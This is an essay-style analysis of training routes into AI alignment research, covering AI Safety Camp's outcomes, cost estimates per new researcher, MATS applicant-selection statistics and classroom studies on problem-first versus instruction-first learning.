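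The organisers have kept this division of labour. For the 11th camp, which ran from January to April 2026, AI Safety Camp asked the leads of research projects to have some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate, an internship at an AI safety organisation or an earlier safety programme. Their project idea didn't have to be original, but they had to understand it and know why they wanted to work on it. Organisers helped applicants improve their plans, then judged the revised versions. Those accepted picked their own teams, whose members worked ten hours a week and joined weekly meetings. The *11th edition* page listed 27 public projects.

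Participants therefore still learn by doing, but most no longer practise choosing a problem, which was Wentworth's first exercise for newcomers. At ten hours a week, a camp takes little more time than the shortest of the seven levels in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*.

What participants learn depends heavily on the project. According to AI Safety Camp's summaries, a team of six set out in 2023 to study soft optimisation, which means having an AI pursue its goal less forcefully in case the goal is slightly wrong. They planned to investigate variations on an existing algorithm, but spent most of their time on the foundations and philosophy of agents. They concluded that an AI with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal should simply maximise its expected value, but that in some situations a small error in the AI's starting assumptions could do a lot of harm. The team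 ended up questioning why anyone would want the algorithm, which is roughly what supporters of the problems-first view hope for.

Another team that year wrote draft text for the safety standards that support the European Union's AI Act. Its lead sat on the committee writing those standards, so the members had an expert to guide them and somewhere to send their work. One member, Ariel Gil, went on to work at the AI Standards Lab, which, according to AI Safety Camp's 2025 funding appeal, grew out of a camp project.

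At the 2025 AI Safety Camp, Demski lectured four newcomers on his research agenda and met each of them one-to-one every week. The camp reports that all four helped revise his paper and two became co-authors. This was much closer to an apprenticeship than to starting from scratch. Shimi worried that apprenticeships would pass on a mentor's assumptions.

The reviewer thought the camp was mainly useful for helping people find out whether alignment research suited them (35% of its value) and letting them show others what they could do (30%). Research results accounted for only 15%. Ellen broadly agreed about the first five camps, but said that seriously attempting research together helped people make real progress towards contributing. The reviewer also noticed that a short, fixed schedule suits projects that resemble engineering and discourages the "inherent flailing around" of conceptual work.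 Learning by doing can therefore push people towards ML because of the deadline, even when the organisers have no preference for it.

The camp's record is weaker evidence about complete beginners. The participants the reviewer met had typically spent one to three years thinking about alignment and had good ML skills or other useful expertise. They may have done well because of this preparation.

Some people who like the format want newcomers to get more help judging what matters. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, asked the organisers to filter projects more strictly. Leong argued that newcomers would develop a better sense of impact if every project had a strong case for how it would help. Linsefors replied that the camp already required projects to have a case that made sense. In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp said it intended to evaluate research assumptions more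 rigorously when people apply, so that participants would develop "stronger research intuitions" as well as learning by doing.

Linsefors stepped back from organising in 2025 but stayed on as an adviser, leaving Robert Kralisch and Ellen in charge. In early 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* requested between $20,000 and $90,000 for the next camp. The programme now also hosts projects, coordinated by Ellen, that aim to slow or stop AI development.

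### Wentworth's verdict on training

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth considered whether the field could train the people it needed instead of recruiting people who already had the skills. He had tried training people "to some extent" and now thought that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". He argued that people without that background can't see any way to start on the core problems. He did not say what had become of the people he trained, so this view, like his 2022 estimates, is a personal impression.

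He no longer hopes that a short programme can make up for missing technical knowledge. In 2022, he had called speeding up newcomers' progress one of the most tractable ways for training programmes to add value, and he expected most of his material to work for many more people. He may still have been right about what the exercises teach. Builder/breaker helps people more with seeing why a plan fails than with learning the mathematics or physics needed to design a better one. A participant could learn to recognise bad ideas three years sooner and still be unable to come up with good ones.

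Most of his 2021 advice still holds despite this verdict, because he wrote it for people who were already well prepared. He still wants them to start with the hardest problems, whether or not they have a doctorate. He has only an undergraduate degree himself, though someone has compared the list of things he studied to a home-made doctoral programme. The verdict is worst for people without that kind of background who hoped to learn what they needed by working on alignment.

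He did not turn to the ML-first view either, since the people he most often sees making initial progress are physicists. An undergraduate who took his conclusion seriously would spend the next several years mainly on mathematics and the sciences, and would probably not apply to AI Safety Camp yet.

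## What career records, selection data and learning experiments show

Wentworth and Shimi judged their own programmes within months of running them. AI Safety Camp has existed long enough for others to look up what its participants did next. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research tried to count how many people had become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

### Careers after AI Safety Camp

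Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants of the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all took place online. Twenty-one of them (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

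They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (the assessment says five elsewhere). Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings are most likely to answer such a survey, so the true share for whom the camp was pivotal is probably below four in 24. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

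The main figure is statistically uncertain, since eight people out of 101 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 15%. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Many applicants to a research camp would have published something within a few years anyway, and comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would have given some idea of how many. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* raised the same problem, because participants were already becoming more involved in the field when they arrived.

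The assessment was not fully independent either. The camp's organisers commissioned it and paid Arb $10,000. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. They and the organisers could comment on the report before publication, and Leech appears in it as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. Holton, who led the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody who owed their career to the camp, but found several clear cases.

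Even if the 5–10% figure is right, it is weak evidence about how newcomers should learn. Most teams in the fourth and fifth camps chose their own topics, while mentors proposed the topics in the sixth, but the assessment doesn't report the camps separately. Many of the projects were ML projects anyway.

One of the camp's alumni said it mainly gave them a "hero licence", meaning encouragement and less uncertainty, which a welcoming ML course might also have provided. Another had just left a job and spent four months building skills, working on a camp project and taking an introductory alignment course. This person then attended MATS and went on to independent research. Their career doesn't clearly support either side of the argument.

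A yes-or-no count also misses people who would have entered the field anyway, but later. In a funding appeal by AI Safety Camp, Ariel Gil, whose work on European AI standards began at the camp, guessed that without it he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. Someone from MATS commented on Arb's assessment that much of MATS's value also comes from speeding people up, and thought that even "wizard software engineers" generally need help getting started in a field so pre-paradigmatic. Wentworth had used the same premise, that the field is pre-paradigmatic, to argue for starting without a course.

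### The cost of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin also estimated what the camp spends for each researcher it adds to the field. Their calculation uses the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumes about 100 participants. Arb did not calculate the last column below, which applies the survey's 1.6% to the same budgets.

| Annual budget | 10% become researchers | 5% become researchers | 1.6% become researchers |
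|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from its two middle estimates. Arb combined budgets for future camps with success rates from earlier ones, and left out the unpaid time of participants and project leads. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to people building their skills averaged $53,000 a year. Those grants often go to people who are further along, so the lower figure for the camp does not show that the camp is a better way to train someone.

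The result also depends on whose work counts. In the comments, one of the assessment's authors first estimated that the camp produced 333 quality-adjusted years of research per million dollars, then lowered this to about 75 after discounting future work more steeply and excluding everyone who became an engineer rather than a scientist. Someone who holds the ML-first view could reasonably object to excluding the engineers.

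A critic who replied to another funding appeal by AI Safety Camp argued that an assessment should add up the research alumni go on to do, rather than count researchers, because a few researchers produce most of the value. The critic found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list, neither at a top conference. A former participant pointed out that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen.

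Linsefors agreed that the outstanding cases matter, but said that most of the camp's value lies in what people learn and that many alumni had published work not on the list. She was less sure how many of the most successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp. She had asked Arb to interview them for a second report, which does not seem to have appeared. Ellen replied separately that the critic was relying on prestige, which programmes can game.

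The objection matters for the problems-first view because Shimi's case for many strange approaches depends on rare successes. A route that produced fewer researchers but more exceptional ones would look worse in Arb's count. Eight people are also too few to reveal such a difference. If one new researcher in fifty were exceptional, only about 15% of groups of eight would include one.

Linsefors also mentioned a participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more doing other things, but she said many alumni tell her the camp was useful. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought well of the fund's grants to the early camps but expected much less from those after 2021, because the people leading projects seemed markedly weaker. If he is right, the record of camps four to six is a poor guide to later ones.

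### Which applicants MATS mentors chose

An analysis from MATS (2026), dated 10 May 2026, covers applicants' skills before mentors chose among them, across five rounds of applications. It has no named author, no MATS publication seems to confirm it, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables. The figures below come from the tables.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. An AI model scored the applications of those interested in empirical research and combined the scores into a total. Research skill made up 50% of the total, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. ML engineering was half of the technical ability score, or 17.5% of the total. Most of those who reached the final stage were selected on this total. Finalists then applied to individual streams, each run by one or more mentors, and the mentors ranked the applicants they wanted.

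MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* fitted a statistical model to data on 480 finalists, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one mentor's stream, to see which scores predicted being ranked. Research skill, adjusted for how closely the person's experience matched the streams they chose, had by far the largest coefficient, at 1.275. Mathematics came second at 0.522, followed by software engineering at 0.330 and soft skills at 0.105. The coefficient for ML engineering was −0.195, so among finalists with the same other scores, those with higher ML engineering scores were slightly less likely to be ranked.

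This is weaker evidence against the ML-first view than it first appears, because the finalists had already passed a filter that counted ML skill. When a group varies little in some quality, that quality can't explain much of the difference in outcomes within the group, a problem statisticians call range restriction. This may also explain why the finding seems at odds with what MATS staff had said, that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out ML research.

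Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 at each ML score from 1 to 10. Mentors would take a fifth of the people at each score from 7 to 10 and nobody below 7. In the full group, ML skill matters a great deal, because mentors want 80 of the 400 higher scorers and none of the other 600. If a filter has already removed everyone below 7, the remaining applicants all have a one-in-five chance, whatever their score. The ML score then doesn't predict which of them mentors will take, even though mentors would have rejected anyone who scored below 7.

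The real filter was looser, because applicants could make up for weak ML engineering with strength elsewhere, but it still reduced the variation among finalists. According to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher total than a randomly chosen unranked one 82% of the time among everyone who applied for empirical research, but only 68% of the time among finalists. Some of that drop is automatic, because applicants who don't reach the final stage can't be ranked.

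The model also left out many successful applicants. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports 791 empirical finalists, of whom streams ranked 147. The model covered only the 480 finalists with complete scores. Streams ranked about 14% of those 480 and about 26% of the 311 excluded finalists, so the excluded finalists were not a random sample.

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides the streams by research area. The coefficient for ML engineering, which is negative overall, is positive in all three areas with enough data: interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control and oversight. For the dangerous-capability tests, it is the largest of the five coefficients. Interpretability mentors favoured mathematics most, followed by research skill, while control and oversight mentors favoured software engineering and soft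 skills. Someone choosing what to study might therefore learn more from the results for a particular area than from the overall result.

According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 people reached the final stage because of a high score on a general coding test rather than their total score. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had got through in the normal way. The numbers are small, but they suggest that technical skill can still win over mentors when an applicant's other scores are weaker.

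The ML score may also be a poor measure of ML skill. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one stream and gave selected finalists a five-hour research-engineering test, which 87 completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between these finalists' ML scores and their test results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 87 had already passed several filters, so a weak correlation was likely even if the score measures ML skill well. Still, if the score doesn't identify the better research engineers, its failure to predict mentors' choices is weak evidence about the value of learning ML.

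### Who does well once admitted

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' coding scores with both admission and mentors' later ratings. It covers three earlier rounds in which applicants took the same general coding test. When one person who got in was compared with one who didn't, the admitted person had the higher score 70–78% of the time. Reviewers probably saw the scores, which would explain part of this. But among the people MATS admitted, coding scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in groups of 57, 70 and 71 people.

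Range restriction applies here as well, because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted. Selection can also hide a skill's value when strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. If one person scores 9 for coding and 5 for research skill, another scores 5 and 9, and both get in and do equally well, comparing them suggests that coding makes no difference. Someone who scored 5 on both might have done much worse, but never got in.

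Better coders tended to get lower ratings for how well they fitted MATS's mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The same effect could explain this, if reviewers admitted weaker coders only when they seemed especially committed. The correlations are equally consistent with the Lightcone critic's worry that the programme attracts people who mainly want ML jobs.

Mentors' ratings are hard to predict from applications. The models in MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three rounds, even when tested on the same people used to build them. Mentors also tended to give a person similar marks for everything, so you can't reliably tell from the ratings whether someone was good at ML but poor at choosing problems.

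Past publications are somewhat more informative. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the strongest predictor of later publications in the two rounds that had such scores, though the samples were 21 and 87 people. Together with the importance of research skill in selection, this favours getting research experience early. It doesn't show whether that research should be on alignment's hardest problems, because a good ML paper counts towards both scores. The selection results above all concern applicants for empirical work, so they aren't evidence about what a conceptual researcher needs.

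### Problems before lessons

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of the two routes into alignment. The evidence for ML skills courses has the same gap as the evidence for AI Safety Camp. ARENA, which teaches ML engineering for alignment, acknowledged after its second round that it was hard to measure what difference it had made. Its fourth round admitted people who had passed a coding test and interviews. ARENA reported that ten of them had more than four years' experience in software engineering. Their later success might therefore owe little to the course.

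A trial comparing the two routes would have to assign similar newcomers to them at random and follow them for years. Suppose 8% of people on one route became alignment researchers and 16% on the other. The trial would need about 520 people, split evenly between the routes, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. AI Safety Camp's ninth edition had 130 participants.

The closest experiments to this question come from classrooms. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Some students tried to solve problems before a teacher explained the ideas behind them, while others had the explanation first. Those who began with the problems did better by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, which would put a typical student in that group ahead of about 64% of the other group. The advantage was larger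 when teachers closely followed a method called productive failure, in which students attempt a carefully designed problem, usually fail, and then compare their attempts with the right solution. Among children in about the second to fifth years of school, the results favoured explaining first.

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued for much more guidance in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006). People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner searching for a solution has little capacity left to learn from the search. They thought beginners learn more from worked examples, and that guidance loses its advantage only when learners know enough to guide themselves. Their view fits Wentworth's later emphasis on years of technical study.

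The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark criticised teaching that leaves students to discover things largely on their own. In Sinha and Kapur's comparisons, both groups got the explanation, and the only difference was whether it came before or after the problem. Neither paper supports giving beginners a hard problem and no teaching afterwards.

Classroom problems are a weak guide to alignment because somebody already knows the answers. A teacher can choose a problem whose wrong solutions are instructive, explain the right solution an hour later, and test who has understood. Nobody can do that for a newcomer trying to align an AI much more capable than people. The experiments also measure what students learn over hours or weeks, not whether they can find something new after several years.

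The learning experiments may be a better guide to the parts of the field that have known answers. A newcomer could try to reproduce an ML result before reading the original code, or look for a flaw in an old alignment proposal before reading the counterexample. The SmartVault problem would suit the second exercise well, because Christiano and colleagues published both the proposals and the ways they fail.
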